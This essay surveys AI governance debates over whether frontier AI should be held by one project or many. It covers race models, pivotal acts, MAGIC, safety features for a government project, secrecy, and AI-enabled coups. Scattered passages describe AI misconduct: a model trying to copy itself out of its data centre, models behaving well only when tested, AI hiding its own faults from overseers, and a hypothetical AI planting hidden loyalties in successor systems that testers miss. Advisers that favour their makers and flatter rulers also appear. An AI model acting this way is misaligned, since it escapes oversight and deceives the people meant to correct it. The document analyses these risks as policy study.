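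The unilateralist's curse is a stronger argument for joint decisions than for a single holder. Bostrom and colleagues point out that a group could escape the curse by letting its tallest member decide everything, but the group would then have no protection against that person's errors. A company or government with sole control of frontier AI would be in much the same position as the tallest member. A vote among several holders would be safer, as long as none of them could ignore the result.

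People who know about the curse can also reduce it without any agreement. In one version of the model, two people do best if each acts only when the estimated value is at least 0.54 standard deviations above zero. With four people, the threshold rises to 1. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, similarly argues that the curse does not affect everyone, because people who know that they are fallible will act more cautiously. This is true of careful people who want what is best for everyone, but it is less reassuring about a company that would profit from acting first, and it does not apply to a terrorist.

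A different objection is that acting alone has often turned out well. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* cites an admission by Bostrom and colleagues that the historical record does not clearly favour conformity. Daniel Ellsberg, for example, leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret American study of the Vietnam War, although most others with access to them presumably thought he should not. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that past societies may have been too obedient for other reasons. The historical record is also a poor guide to mistakes that would kill everyone, because it cannot include any.

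The working paper also raises the worry that deference may help groups that are already too powerful. If the bosses of a criminal cartel all learn to respect the majority's view, the cartel becomes more stable and everyone else is worse off. The holders of frontier AI might likewise cooperate well with one another at the public's expense.

Bostrom and colleagues say that the curse also applies, in a milder form, to acts that people can reverse, because reversing them wastes effort and people may notice the harm too late. Still, a mistake is much less worrying if it can be reversed. If 100 holders each have a 1% risk of making a serious mistake, we can expect about one such mistake. Society can probably recover from it if it is a service that a company can switch off, but may not be able to if it is a new virus or a dangerous model that thousands of people have already copied.

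### Racing

So far, p has stayed the same however many holders there are. In *Racing to the precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2016) give a reason why p might rise with the number of holders. They model several teams racing to build the first AI, which they assume will be powerful enough to transform the world. Each team can go faster by neglecting safety. In this model, extra teams and greater enmity between teams can both increase the danger, especially if taking risks matters more than skill in winning the race. More surprisingly, the danger also grows as the teams learn more about each other.

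An example with invented numbers shows how such a race works. Two teams each choose a safety level between 0 and 1, which is the chance that their AI will work without disaster if they finish first. A team's speed is its skill minus its safety level. The leader's skill is 0.3 higher than the follower's, and both teams know this. Suppose each team considers a victory by the other as bad as a disaster. The follower is then willing to give up all safety, so the leader can't choose a safety level above 0.3 if it wants to stay ahead, which leaves a 70% chance of disaster.

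With less enmity, the leader can be more careful. Suppose that the follower considers the leader's success half as good as its own. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6, the follower can overtake only by lowering its own safety level below 0.3. It would then have less than a 30% chance of success, which is worth less to it than a 60% chance of the leader succeeding, so it has no reason to try. The chance of disaster falls to 40%. If the follower considered the leader's success at least 70% as good as its own, the leader could be completely safe.

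The effect of an extra team depends on how skilled it is. If enmity were total, a third team just 0.1 behind the leader would force the leader down to a safety level of 0.1 and raise the chance of disaster to 90%. A team further behind than the existing follower would change nothing. A team that entered 0.5 ahead of everyone else would make the race safer, because it would have more room for caution than the old leader. If the leader's skill advantage were greater than 1, no rival could catch up by neglecting safety, however many there were.

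Information about rivals' progress can also help or harm in a particular race. A team that discovers it is far ahead can slow down and take more care, while teams that discover they are level have no room for care. Armstrong and colleagues find that the harm outweighs the help. This is awkward for people who want AI companies to be more open, though the finding concerns only what teams know about each other's progress. Rivals who could verify each other's safety measures might trust each other more and feel less need to hurry.

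The race model supports reducing the number of leading developers more than it supports restricting everybody else. In the example, the danger comes from the closest rival, so banning the teams at the back would not reduce it. The leading American laboratories are reportedly only a few months apart, and the model predicts the least caution when rivals are that close. Merging a country's laboratories would end the race between them, but not the race with another country.

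The model also assumes that coming first decides everything. If a team could finish second and still do well, it would have less reason to gamble. A plan to give one winner permanent control of AI would give teams more reason to gamble, because losing would be worse. Such a plan might make the world safer once it was in force but more dangerous in the years before, as each laboratory or government tried to be the one in control.

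### One holder, or many defenders

Reducing the number of holders to one would remove both the race and the curse, but it would not necessarily minimise the risk. By the simple formula, one holder with a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe is as dangerous as five holders with a 1% chance each. A sole holder would have more time to be careful, but nobody of equal ability would be there to notice its mistakes, and nobody could resist if it turned its AI on the public. If these disadvantages made it more than five times as dangerous as each of the five would have been, concentration would increase the risk.

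Another objection is that holders can also be defenders. A hospital with a frontier model could use it to find weaknesses in its own computers before a criminal did. If 100 holders together could stop 95% of the fatal acts any of them attempted, they would pose about the same risk as five holders who could stop none. Whether defence can work that well depends on the offence-defence balance, meaning whether a technology helps attackers or defenders more when both have it.

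The physicist Michael Nielsen wants much more defence but doubts that it will appear by itself. In *Which Future?* (2026), he asks how a civilisation can increase what he calls the supply of safety. Companies provide a lot of safety when accidents are visible and hurt their own customers. Airlines, for example, have cut deaths per passenger roughly fiftyfold over about fifty years. Markets provide much less safety when the harm appears slowly or falls on other people, as with asbestos and polluted rivers. Nielsen expects many of the dangers from advanced AI to be like this.

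He does not think making AI systems obedient will be enough. In an earlier essay, *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (2024), he points out that a perfectly obedient system could do enormous damage if it belonged to a doomsday cult or a dictator. This is an argument against having many holders, one of which might be a cult, as well as against having a single holder, who might be a dictator.

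Nielsen compares building safeguards into an AI model to trying to make matches safe. People protect themselves from fire with slow-burning materials, alarms and building codes, not by redesigning the match, and by 2014 Americans were spending more than $300 billion a year on fire safety. The equivalent for engineered viruses might be buildings with much cleaner air and devices that detect infections early. These measures would protect people no matter who held the dangerous technology, so they would weaken the case for keeping it in few hands. But they are expensive and slow, and Nielsen worries that AI could speed up the discovery of new threats much more than it speeds up the response.

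Most successful safety systems also involve surveillance, and Nielsen takes seriously the power this gives the watchers. He thinks that relying on trusted authorities is "a recipe for authoritarianism". He would rather build limits into the technology, so that the watchers can learn only what they need to know. For example, some encryption methods might let a DNA company check an order for dangerous sequences without being able to read the customer's design. Researchers have proposed similar methods that would let a weapons inspector confirm that a warhead is genuine without learning how it works.

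Nielsen admits that nobody yet knows how to provide safety in this way in every case. He also accepts that some inventions might be impossible to defend against. In the earlier essay, he writes that if someone found a cheap and easy way to create a large black hole on the Earth's surface, the only protection would probably be to suppress the branches of science that led to it. He considers that example implausible, but he worries about self-replicating machines too small to see, which might be almost as hard to stop.

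## Proposals for a single project or a small trusted group

Several researchers have proposed giving one team, one government or one group of countries control of the most advanced AI. Most of the proposals concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at nearly all mental work, and the more capable systems that might follow it. The proposals differ on who should control the AI, whom to exclude, what to use it for, who could overrule the controller, and how the arrangement would end.

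### Pivotal acts

The most drastic proposal relies on whichever careful team builds powerful AI first. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), expects superhuman AI to kill everyone unless its developers solve problems that nobody yet knows how to solve. Even if one team solved them, a careless team might build a deadly system a few months later. In 2022 he argued that the first team would therefore have to perform a "pivotal act", an action drastic enough to stop anyone else from building an AI that destroys the world. His usual example is an AI that destroys the world's advanced computer chips. He does not recommend this, but uses it to show how powerful the AI would have to be.

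The team would control the AI, and everyone else would lose the chance to build one, whether they agreed or not. Nobody outside could overrule the team, because asking for permission would give others time to prevent the act. In theory the arrangement ends once the act is done, but people can rebuild chip factories, so the team would have to repeat the act periodically or find a way to make it permanent.

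Andrew Critch, another AI researcher in Berkeley, objected the same year that even planning a pivotal act is dangerous. If rivals learn that a laboratory intends to disable their computers as soon as it can, they have a reason to hurry, neglect safety or strike first, and governments have a reason to treat the laboratory as an enemy. Critch would rather the laboratory show the world how dangerous its AI is and leave enforcement to governments.

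Critch's alternative fails if governments ignore the warning. A team that was sure everyone was about to die might then go ahead anyway. But the unilateralist's curse would apply, because the first of several teams to act would probably be the one most overconfident about its own AI.

### The Project

A government has a better claim than a private team to make decisions on this scale. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in his essay series *Situational Awareness* that by 2027 or 2028 the US government would be running some kind of AGI project, which he called "the Project". He thought it reckless to leave superintelligence to start-ups, which he believed could not protect it from Chinese spies. He expected the laboratories' best researchers to move to a secure site, and their companies to work with the government much as aircraft manufacturers work with the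 Pentagon.

The Project would exist mainly to stay ahead of China, and Aschenbrenner hoped that a comfortable lead would leave time for safety. The president would command it, with Congress and the courts as checks. Eventually the United States and its closest allies would offer other countries a share of the benefits if they agreed not to build superintelligence themselves.

Some officials have favored a single project. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) cites a 2024 report to Congress in which the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission urged a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI.

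Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, examine a "US National Project" based on the ideas of Aschenbrenner and Amodei. They list seven challenges. The United States would have to stay ahead of other countries, keep advanced AI from terrorists, avoid war, overcome any technical limits, keep control of its AI, turn its lead into a decisive advantage, and prevent anyone from using the project to seize power at home. If it had an independent 90% chance of meeting each challenge, it would have a 48% chance of meeting all seven. The chances are probably not independent, because a large lead would help with several challenges at once, but the plan would still depend on meeting all seven.

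Barnett and Scher also rate the risks of several possible futures. They expect that replacing today's lightly regulated competition between companies with a national project would reduce the risk of misuse from high to low, but raise the risks of war and lasting authoritarian rule from medium to high. They expect the risk of losing control of AI to stay high, because countries would race each other instead of companies. These ratings are judgements, and Barnett and Scher work at MIRI, which wants an international halt. But if the ratings are right, a national project could disappoint people who support it mainly because they fear loss of control.

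### An alliance led by the United States

Other countries might find an American project less threatening if some of them joined it. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) suggests a partnership between private companies and the governments of the United States and its democratic allies. Members might include Britain, Canada, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, France and the Netherlands.

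The partnership's members would agree to buy the next generation of AI chips in advance and use them to train one frontier model as a pilot. If the pilot went well, they would buy the following generation and train a larger model. They would decide every year or two whether to continue.

The partnership would absorb the remaining private and national projects only after that. Under Belfield's proposal, chipmakers would sell their best chips to the partnership first, and eventually perhaps to nobody else, but no one would be banned from training frontier models. When the partnership had finished training a model, it could pass the chips on to licensed companies and buy newer ones. A company that refused to join could still build smaller models or adapt the partnership's models, but it would always be a generation behind.

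In the last phase, the partnership would make agreements with adversaries. Belfield would keep China out because of the risk of theft, but the partnership might tell China when it was training a model, share edited safety tests, and perhaps admit inspectors. He also expects China to be less afraid of a surprise attack by an alliance, because the US government would find it hard to persuade its allies and several companies to join a secret plan.

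Belfield considers letting members vote, but he expects the US government to insist on making the final decisions, since otherwise it could be outvoted. Allies would be consulted, and they could leave. The threat to leave would give them some influence, because the United States depends on ASML, a Dutch company, and TSMC, a Taiwanese one, for its most advanced chips. But the data centres would be in the United States, so a country that left could not take the model with it. The threat would be strongest while each new model needed new chips, and weakest if the partnership had an AI so powerful that it no longer needed its allies, which is when they would most want to restrain it.

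Belfield judges that the alliance would be more legitimate, safe and peaceful than either a private project or a purely national one, and less prone to misuse by its own leaders. He thinks it would also be less secure than a national project and the hardest of the three to bring about. He accepts that going from about four leading projects to one would concentrate power further, but points out that rising costs are already pushing almost everyone else out. The plan assumes that better AI will keep requiring far more computing power. If a small company found a cheap way to train a frontier model, the partnership could not exclude it by buying up the best chips.

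### A worldwide monopoly

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, go further and propose a single project for the whole world. Countries would sign a treaty to create one institution, MAGIC, and ban advanced AI development everywhere else. *Taking control* (2023), a policy paper that recommends the same institution, adds that MAGIC should have a policing role, helping to prevent illegal development.

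People often compare plans like this to CERN, the European physics laboratory where many countries share expensive equipment. But CERN does not stop anyone else from building a particle collider. A "CERN for AI" without a ban would add another holder of frontier AI. MAGIC would reduce the number of holders only because of its ban.

The ban would work by limiting computing power. Member states would require cloud companies to block any training run above a set number of calculations, and they would stop selling advanced chips to countries that refused to join or broke the rules. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest a limit of 10^24 calculations. By Belfield's figures, OpenAI's GPT-4 took about twenty times that many, so the limit would have ruled out a model already on sale in 2023. The limit would also have to fall over time, because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models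 with fewer calculations. A ban that at first affected a few giant companies might therefore later affect universities and small businesses too.

Hausenloy and colleagues do not think it would be enough to test models after companies build them, because a model might become dangerous during training. MAGIC would start with models about as capable as existing ones and try to prove them safe. If it succeeded, it would slowly move on to more capable models; otherwise, it would stop and wait for a breakthrough. Its first products might be medical discoveries, which it would share with all member states.

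MAGIC would be one of the most closely guarded places on Earth. Its scientists would have to accept background checks and monitoring of their private lives, and they could go to prison for revealing secrets. Hausenloy and colleagues acknowledge that such a closed institution might make slower progress on safety than many independent groups, and they would consider a network of fewer than ten laboratories instead. Because they also see a conflict between security and inclusion, they would let many countries join the ban but only a few take part in the most advanced research. Most members would therefore give up the right to build advanced AI without being able to see for themselves what MAGIC was building. The paper does not discuss whether governments would agree to the ban.

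| | Pivotal act | The Project | Allied partnership | MAGIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the AI? | The first team able to act | The US government and its contractors | The US government, with allies and companies | One institution created by treaty |
| Who is excluded? | Everyone else | Rival states, and companies that stay outside | China and other adversaries, then companies that do not join | All other developers |
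| What is it for? | Stopping all other dangerous projects | Beating China and leaving time for safety | Sharing costs, keeping a lead and training models safely | Proving AI safe, then sharing its benefits |
| Who can overrule the holder? | Nobody | The president, Congress and the courts | The US government, while allies can only object or leave | The member states together |
| How does it end? | When no one else can build dangerous AI | With a deal to share benefits in return for restraint | Possibly with arms control agreements | The ban is long-term, while MAGIC slowly builds stronger systems |

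The plans are vaguest about how the projects would end. Belfield's partners could stop after any generation of chips, but once the partnership had absorbed its competitors, stopping would leave only its adversaries at the frontier. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* raises the possibility that, if AI progress became fast enough, the first project to build AGI might gradually become a world government in practice, even if nobody had planned it. An agreement to dissolve the project would then depend on its leaders' willingness to keep their word.

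### Safety features for a government project

Hastings-Woodhouse proposes seven features to make AGI development safer if the US government centralises it, but takes no position on whether it should. She drew on interviews with experts in AI safety and governance but does not report how many people were interviewed or how much they agreed, so it is hard to know how widely experts support the features.

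Suppose an engineer notices that a half-trained model is trying to copy itself out of the data centre. Hastings-Woodhouse would give him an emergency channel to the project's leaders, protection against retaliation, and a formal way to challenge them if they dismissed his concern. He could also have the training stopped at once by telling a duty officer, who would be kept away from the model so that it could not manipulate her. To keep the training stopped, he would need approval from increasingly senior people, with a board making the final decision. The president could also order an immediate halt.

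The board would consist mainly of civilian technical experts, and an act of Congress would make its decisions binding. Developers would need its approval before training a model, refining it, using it inside the project, or connecting it to more systems. Each time, they would have to convince a supermajority of the board that it was safe to continue.

Other people would check the developers' work. An audit team would look for broken rules and weak safeguards, while a separate team would estimate the chance of a catastrophe. A third office would track China's progress. It would be independent of the developers, who might exaggerate the threat to justify going faster. It would also prepare for emergencies, including an attempted coup by people inside the project.

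One of the other two features is a team to develop ways to verify international limits on AI, so that the United States could pause without simply trusting China to do the same. The other is a limit on how much AI could speed up its own research. Hastings-Woodhouse warns that if AI made research thirty times faster, people might need to spend at least thirty times as many hours checking it.

A single project can adopt strict rules without worrying that a less careful American company will overtake it. But the rules help only if tests can detect the danger. Models may behave well because they recognise that they are being tested, and nobody yet knows how to show convincingly that a system much more capable than today's would be safe. Hastings-Woodhouse concludes that a project following her rules would probably have to pause, and thinks it should accept the delay. Leaders might find that hard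 if they had promised to beat China.

The features would also do much less to prevent tyranny than to prevent accidents. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests that the president could appoint the board, subject to Senate approval, and she would confine it as far as possible to technical safety. An AI that reliably did whatever the president asked might pass every safety test, and the board would then have little authority to object if he used it to monitor his opponents. She says the risk of concentrating power deserves serious attention, but mostly leaves it outside the scope of her paper.

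### One Western project or several

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, compares a single project with several in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), looking at racing, security and power. Its best guess is that a single project would probably do more harm than good, but it is very unsure.

A single project would end the race between Western companies, though teams inside it might still compete. It is less clear how much this would improve safety, because governments could instead slow the race by regulating the companies, and competition can sometimes make companies more careful. For example, a company might look for flaws in a rival's model, or publish safety research to improve its reputation.

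A single project could ease or intensify the race with China. It could increase the American lead by combining all Western chips, and a leader who is further ahead can be more careful, as in Armstrong and colleagues' race model. But a large government project might be slow and bureaucratic, and China might respond by merging its own laboratories, stealing more secrets or blockading Taiwan. Politicians who had justified the project as a way to beat China might also find it hard to pause when they needed to.

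The effect on security is also uncertain. A single project would have fewer systems to protect and could spend more on protecting them. But it would be a more tempting target, and a very large project would have many employees who might leak information. Forethought thinks a single project would be better at keeping AI away from terrorists than from China, because China would have the means and a stronger motive to attack it. It also sees no reason in principle why the US government could not protect several projects.

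Forethought is more confident that a single project would concentrate power. The project would face no Western rival and would have less reason to sell its best AI. It would also work more closely with the government than any one of several companies could. If someone secretly trained the AI to obey him, fewer independent experts could notice. The government could require the project to share its models and obey limits, but it could later drop these requirements. A company with competitors must keep selling good products to survive, whatever the government's policy is.

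Much of the disagreement depends on how likely AI is to escape human control. Suppose a single project would cut that risk by a fifth but raise the risk of dictatorship by three percentage points. Someone who puts the risk of losing control at 5% would expect the project to cut it by one point, while someone who puts it at 50% would expect a cut of ten points, so only the second would expect the cut to exceed the added risk of dictatorship. Forethought puts the risk from misaligned AI below 10%, which helps explain why it worries more about concentrated power. It also doubts that centralising would do much to reduce the risk of an AI takeover.

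Forethought does not think a single project is inevitable. Rising costs will reduce the number of competitors, but if AGI earns more than twice what it costs to develop, two companies can share the market and both profit. Forethought also thinks that having a good version of either arrangement, one project or several, matters more than the number of projects. A single project could, for example, be limited to training and testing models that many companies then adapt and sell.

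### Secrecy

The argument that fewer holders means less risk assumes that each holder's chance of making a fatal mistake doesn't depend on the number of holders. Former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo argues in AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* that a small, secretive group would be more likely to make such a mistake.

He expects whoever builds AGI first to hide it for months, for fear of a public backlash and of giving rivals a reason to speed up. Only a few dozen people would then be responsible for checking whether the AI was trustworthy. A similarly small group of company leaders and White House officials would decide which warnings to take seriously. The company would want the president to support the project from the start, because a president who first heard about it when an employee exposed it might shut it down. If the president already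 knew, he would be more likely to regard the employee as a traitor.

Kokotajlo distinguishes faults that an AI does not try to hide from faults that lead it to stop people from noticing or fixing them. The first kind may be a nuisance that engineers soon correct. He thinks a single fault of the second kind could be catastrophic once an AI is more capable than its developers and has access to important systems. The people in charge might not see it, partly because they would want to believe their own safety methods had worked.

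The number of people looking for faults in a system might matter. If 30 people each have a 1% chance of spotting a hidden fault, and they search independently, the chance that at least one of them finds it is 26%. With 300 people, it is 95%. But people with similar training tend to miss the same things, so the real improvement would be smaller. Outsiders are probably less likely than colleagues to share blind spots.

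If the AI did work as intended, the same small group could use it to take over the government. Kokotajlo used to think the best protection was for good people to build AGI first. He now thinks even good people would be tempted to abuse so much power. For example, they might fear prosecution for risks they had taken earlier and ask the AI how to avoid it.

A supporter of a single project can reply that Kokotajlo's argument is about secrecy, and that a single project need not be secret. Several competing companies could each build AGI in secret, so having more projects would not solve the problem by itself. Kokotajlo's own remedy does not require more projects. He would keep the weights secret but tell the public what the latest systems can do, publish the developers' case that those systems are safe, and let at least ten thousand outside researchers test the models under supervision. This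 would reveal some things to China, but he expects China to learn most of them through spying anyway. A small group would still make the decisions, but far more people could warn it and the public about its mistakes.

Separating secrecy from centralisation would be harder in practice. Belfield's partnership would have some openness built in, because allies would expect to know when it was training a model. MAGIC would be much more secretive. Hausenloy and colleagues would vet its research before sharing it even with scientists from member states. Their concern is serious, because if MAGIC discovered how to get the same abilities from a smaller model, someone else could use the method to make a large model much more powerful. Any project meant to beat a rival will have similar reasons to keep its work secret. A single project could be open, but a government could end that openness in the first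 emergency unless the public had some way to prevent it.

### Support in late 2026

The people who thought hardest about pivotal acts now mostly want to stop frontier AI development rather than win the race. Yudkowsky has called for an international halt to the development of more powerful AI, and Barnett and Scher want governments to build the means to enforce one. They don't oppose strong central authority, since someone would have to monitor the world's advanced chips to enforce a halt.

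Aschenbrenner's Project has not begun, though his forecast runs until 2028 and could yet come true. The United States still has several rival laboratories, and their leaders are asking for other measures. Altman has rejected the idea of one laboratory keeping AI safe on everyone's behalf. Amodei wants outside evaluators and a government that can block particular models, which would regulate the existing companies without merging them.

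Those still interested in an international project are mainly researchers. Around the start of 2026, Forethought published a series on how one might work. One of its models is Intelsat, the organisation through which many countries jointly owned communications satellites. Under this model, AGI would be commercial infrastructure, and a US-led coalition would share control of it through voting rules. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* includes a draft treaty. Its author tentatively favours such a project but has no current plans to continue the research.

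## The argument that a small group is itself the danger

A single project could end the race between laboratories and still leave the world worse off if the people running it used their AI to take over. Opponents of concentrated control consider this a catastrophic risk in its own right, even if no one in the project starts out with bad intentions.

### Why rulers have needed other people

No ruler has ever governed alone. A president who wants to close parliament needs soldiers to block the doors, officials to keep collecting taxes, and a public that goes on working, and any of them can refuse. In established democracies, soldiers also expect other soldiers to refuse, so a plotter has trouble finding his first supporters, and coups there are very rare. Other large undertakings have needed cooperation too. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, as Rose Hadshar notes in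 *Extreme power concentration*, written for the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours.

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, argues that AI could remove this limit by replacing the human supporters a coup used to need. The researchers have in mind AI far beyond the systems of 2025, which would be better than the top human experts at designing weapons, planning, persuading and hacking, and could control robots that do a soldier's job. They think that by 2030 a company might be able to afford to run millions or even billions of copies. Whoever commanded those copies would have the workforce of a state without having to persuade anyone to join.

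AI could also help a ruler stay in power after a coup. A general strike hurts a government because the government needs people's work. If machines do the work, the strikers have nothing to withhold. The ruler could also use AI to do without the allies who helped him, which dictators have never been able to do completely.

### AI that obeys one leader

The most direct way for a small group to seize power requires no secrecy. Suppose a country facing war replaces many of its soldiers with robots. The president is the lawful commander of the armed forces, so he asks for robots that obey him. The developers train them to follow both the law and the president, but in the rush nobody decides which takes priority. If he later orders the robots to arrest the legislature, some may obey.

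Forethought does not expect AI to obey every order by default, because people will scrutinise military systems closely and press for them to follow the law. But it is hard to specify what following the law means in a constitutional crisis, when the president and the legislature both claim that the law supports them. If military robots defer to the supreme court, the judges could stage a coup. Human soldiers would probably ignore a court that declared itself the government, but a robot trained to accept every ruling would obey it. If the robots judge for themselves, the army has to accept weapons that sometimes refuse orders.

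The president would not need to control every robot, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the rest of the army stayed out of the way. He could also do a lot of damage without any robots. Most governments have legal powers that they rarely use because they lack the staff. With enough obedient AI officials, he could have every opponent's tax return examined for mistakes while ignoring those of his friends.

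### Hidden loyalties

An AI system could also seem to serve everyone while secretly working for one person. Forethought thinks the leaders of AI projects are the most likely to arrange this, because they control how the systems are made. One of its scenarios describes how this might happen in a single government project.

In one hypothetical scenario, the US government combines all frontier AI development in Project Prometheus in 2030 and gives wide authority to its director, Dr Nathan Reeves. Once the project's AI can improve itself, he gradually replaces the human researchers with AI systems that answer only to him. He fears Pentagon officials will turn superintelligence into a weapon, so his AI adviser proposes making all future systems secretly loyal to Reeves. Each generation of AI builds the loyalty into the next. Outside testers don't detect this because nobody else has AI as capable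 as his. The armed forces then adopt drones, tanks and communications networks that Reeves secretly controls. When the president tries to escalate a foreign conflict, Reeves has robots surround the White House and declares himself head of state.

Reeves inserts the hidden loyalty because he thinks his AI would be dangerous in other people's hands, which is the same reason many people give for having a single project. He does not set out to become a dictator, so choosing a director with no political ambitions might not have prevented the coup.

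The story shows how the steps could fit together, but not how likely they are. In 2025 Forethought noted that researchers had already trained AI systems to deceive users about their aims. These deceptions were crude, easy to discover, and took a lot of technical work to create, so slipping one into a prominent system unnoticed would have been very difficult. AI that could do the work itself would remove the need for human accomplices. Detection methods will also improve, and may keep up. Auditors could still fail if their AI was much weaker than the project's, or if the project did not let them see how it had trained its models.

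### Exclusive access

Somebody without obedient robots or AI systems secretly loyal to him could still seize power if he had far better AI than everyone else. He might use it to hack into the army's robots, or to design and build a secret force of drones. He might also win elections with AI advice that his opponents could not match, and then use legal loopholes to weaken the courts. If many people had such AI, they could keep one another in check.

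Precautions against misuse can create exclusive access. A company that has built a dangerous hacking model might reasonably keep it from the public, and later from most of its employees. The chief executive could still demand to use it without monitoring, perhaps saying that this would save time or avoid legal trouble. A president could demand the same in the name of national security. If AI takes over AI research, the company also no longer needs hundreds of researchers working with its latest models. Each step has an innocent explanation, but together they could leave a few people with abilities that nobody else knows exist.

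For this reason, Forethought wants companies to share dangerous capabilities with several trusted parties rather than just one. It also cites the risk of a coup as a reason to avoid a single project unless other risks make one necessary.

### Slower routes

Hadshar thinks power could become just as concentrated without a coup, partly for economic reasons. Governments have a selfish interest in keeping citizens healthy and educated, because such citizens earn more and pay more tax. Governments funded by oil often lack this interest and treat their people worse. If AI companies paid most of a country's taxes, its government might listen more to them than to voters. In a more extreme case, one country or company would keep a monopoly on the best AI and grow faster than everyone else until it owned nearly everything. 80,000 Hours calls these possibilities speculative.

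The other reason is that people might not understand what was happening. Companies could hide their progress, or events could move too fast for anyone without the best AI to follow. People might also rely on AI advisers that favoured the companies that built them.

Hadshar illustrates this with an invented company, Apex AI, which holds three of the nine seats on a council that oversees American AI development and supplies the council's AI advisers. When the president proposes to block a merger that would give Apex control of 60% of the country's AI computing power, the council forecasts that this would cause economic collapse and a Chinese victory. When citizens ask their AI assistants, which Apex or its merger partner built, the assistants say the merger is good for the country. The president gives up. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar describes a similar future in which elections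 continue and the candidate who offers the best material benefits wins, but a few oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment.

The slower routes may be harder to resist than a coup because citizens would not know on any particular day that they had to act. They are also harder to tell apart from ordinary lobbying, which democracies have survived so far. AI could instead spread power more widely. If companies keep competing for customers, ordinary people will get steadily better advice. Voters, courts and journalists also have reasons to defend the influence they have now.

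### Who might seize power

Amodei addressed this question in his essay "The Adolescence of Technology", published in January 2026. He worries most about the Chinese Communist Party, because China combines advanced AI with autocratic government and a high-tech surveillance state. He then lists democracies with competitive AI, undemocratic countries that have large data centres but do not build frontier models, and finally AI companies. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he acknowledged that including AI companies was "somewhat awkward" for the head of one.

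He gives much the same reason as Forethought. Autocrats have depended on people to carry out their orders, and there are orders people will refuse. He fears "too small a number of 'fingers on the button'", meaning that a handful of people could run an army of drones without anyone else's cooperation. AI companies have the models, data centres and expertise, and daily contact with millions of users whom they could try to manipulate. But they lack a state's legitimacy and infrastructure, and much of what they would need to do to take over is illegal.

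Amodei's list puts his own industry last, which is convenient for him, but nonplus, who does not run an AI company, also judged a head of government more likely than a company leader to take control. The list is most awkward for supporters of an American project, because democracies come second. Amodei still wants democracies to have powerful AI because he sees no other way to resist autocracies, but he compares them to an immune system that might turn on the body it protects. In February he said he was at least "somewhat uncomfortable" with how much power AI companies had gained "almost by accident", according to Fortune (2026).

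### Whether a tyranny could become permanent

Bostrom argued that stronger global governance might be needed to survive dangerous inventions. The economist Bryan Caplan thinks this remedy could be worse than the danger. On Econlib (2008), he estimated a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government would emerge in the next thousand years and then last for at least a thousand more, though he admitted that this number involved a lot of guesswork. His essay on the subject appeared in a book on global catastrophic risks that Bostrom co-edited, according to 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism*.

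Caplan begins by asking why totalitarian governments have been short-lived. A founder who believes in total control eventually dies, and his successor may not share his beliefs. After Stalin and Mao died, for example, later leaders relaxed much of the repression. A regime could try to isolate future leaders from foreign ideas, but it would then fall behind its rivals in science and industry. Caplan concludes in a post on Econlib (2005) that the great political danger is movement towards world government, and the great technological danger is anything that solves the problem of succession.

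Advanced AI might remove both obstacles. Hadshar points out that AI systems could keep pursuing a dictator's aims after his death, so he would not need a human successor. If the first country to build such AI used it to dominate the others, it would have no rival to fall behind. Caplan's argument long predates today's AI, but it applies well to a worldwide monopoly like MAGIC, which would have no outside competitors by design.

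This does not mean that a world government would probably become totalitarian. Another critic of the idea guesses that, if one were established, the chance of this happening within a century or two would be far below 50%. MAGIC would also be a research institution controlled by many states, not a government. Still, when one country's government makes a mistake, other countries are usually free to do better, and people can sometimes flee to them. A permanent world government would remove both of these safeguards.

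### What unlimited power does to people

Some people would accept the risk of concentrated control if they trusted whoever was in charge. One essay compares a single AGI project to the One Ring in *The Lord of the Rings*, which gives its owner power over everyone else but corrupts even those who want to use it for good. The comparison is about what power does to its owner, and doesn't imply that AI is evil in itself. The essay argues that people behave well partly because they depend on others, who can criticise them, stop working with them or remove them from office. Someone who no longer needed anybody would no longer face these pressures. A project with that much power would also attract people who wanted the power for themselves.

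The essay also objects to the power itself, even if it is used well. A slave with a kind master still lives at the master's mercy, and everyone outside a dominant AI project would be in a similar position. The essay is deliberately one-sided, and its author accepts that a single project might be the least bad option. But the author would have more trust in people who chose it if they recognised that they were wronging everyone else.

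Seth Herd, who writes about AI safety, is more hopeful. He and the pseudonymous writer cousin_it debated the question online, exchanging drafts for about a month so each could answer the other's best arguments. They imagined a superintelligent AI that obeys whoever controls it.

Herd argues that nearly everyone wishes other people more good than harm. Rulers have often been cruel because they were afraid that rivals would overthrow them and perhaps kill their families. A ruler with a loyal superintelligence and no rivals would have nothing to fear. He could get honest advice whenever he asked, and he would be rich enough to make everyone comfortable at almost no cost to himself. Herd therefore expects that secure power would make most people better over time. He puts the chance of a truly horrible ruler at 1% to 10%, given the people most likely to gain control, but stresses that he is very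 unsure.

He also thinks wide access would be worse. If millions of people each had an AI that could invent new weapons or build an even better AI, the first person willing to strike might win everything. Defenders would need to be able to stop every kind of attack. If they could do so only by watching everyone, the watchers would end up with the concentrated power that wide access was supposed to prevent.

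In reply, cousin_it points to King Leopold II, who was good to the Belgians but horrible to the Congolese, to whom he was much less accountable. The early United States had little need for Native Americans' labour, cousin_it notes, and this did not protect them, so a ruler with superintelligence could be dangerous even without Leopold's economic reason to exploit people. Even a well-meaning ruler might impose his religion on everyone. He might also reject any AI that argued with him, and then drift further from reality as the AI he kept flattered him. If access to AI is wide, cousin_it expects defences to improve along with attacks, so that the police, for instance, could shoot down an assassin's drone.

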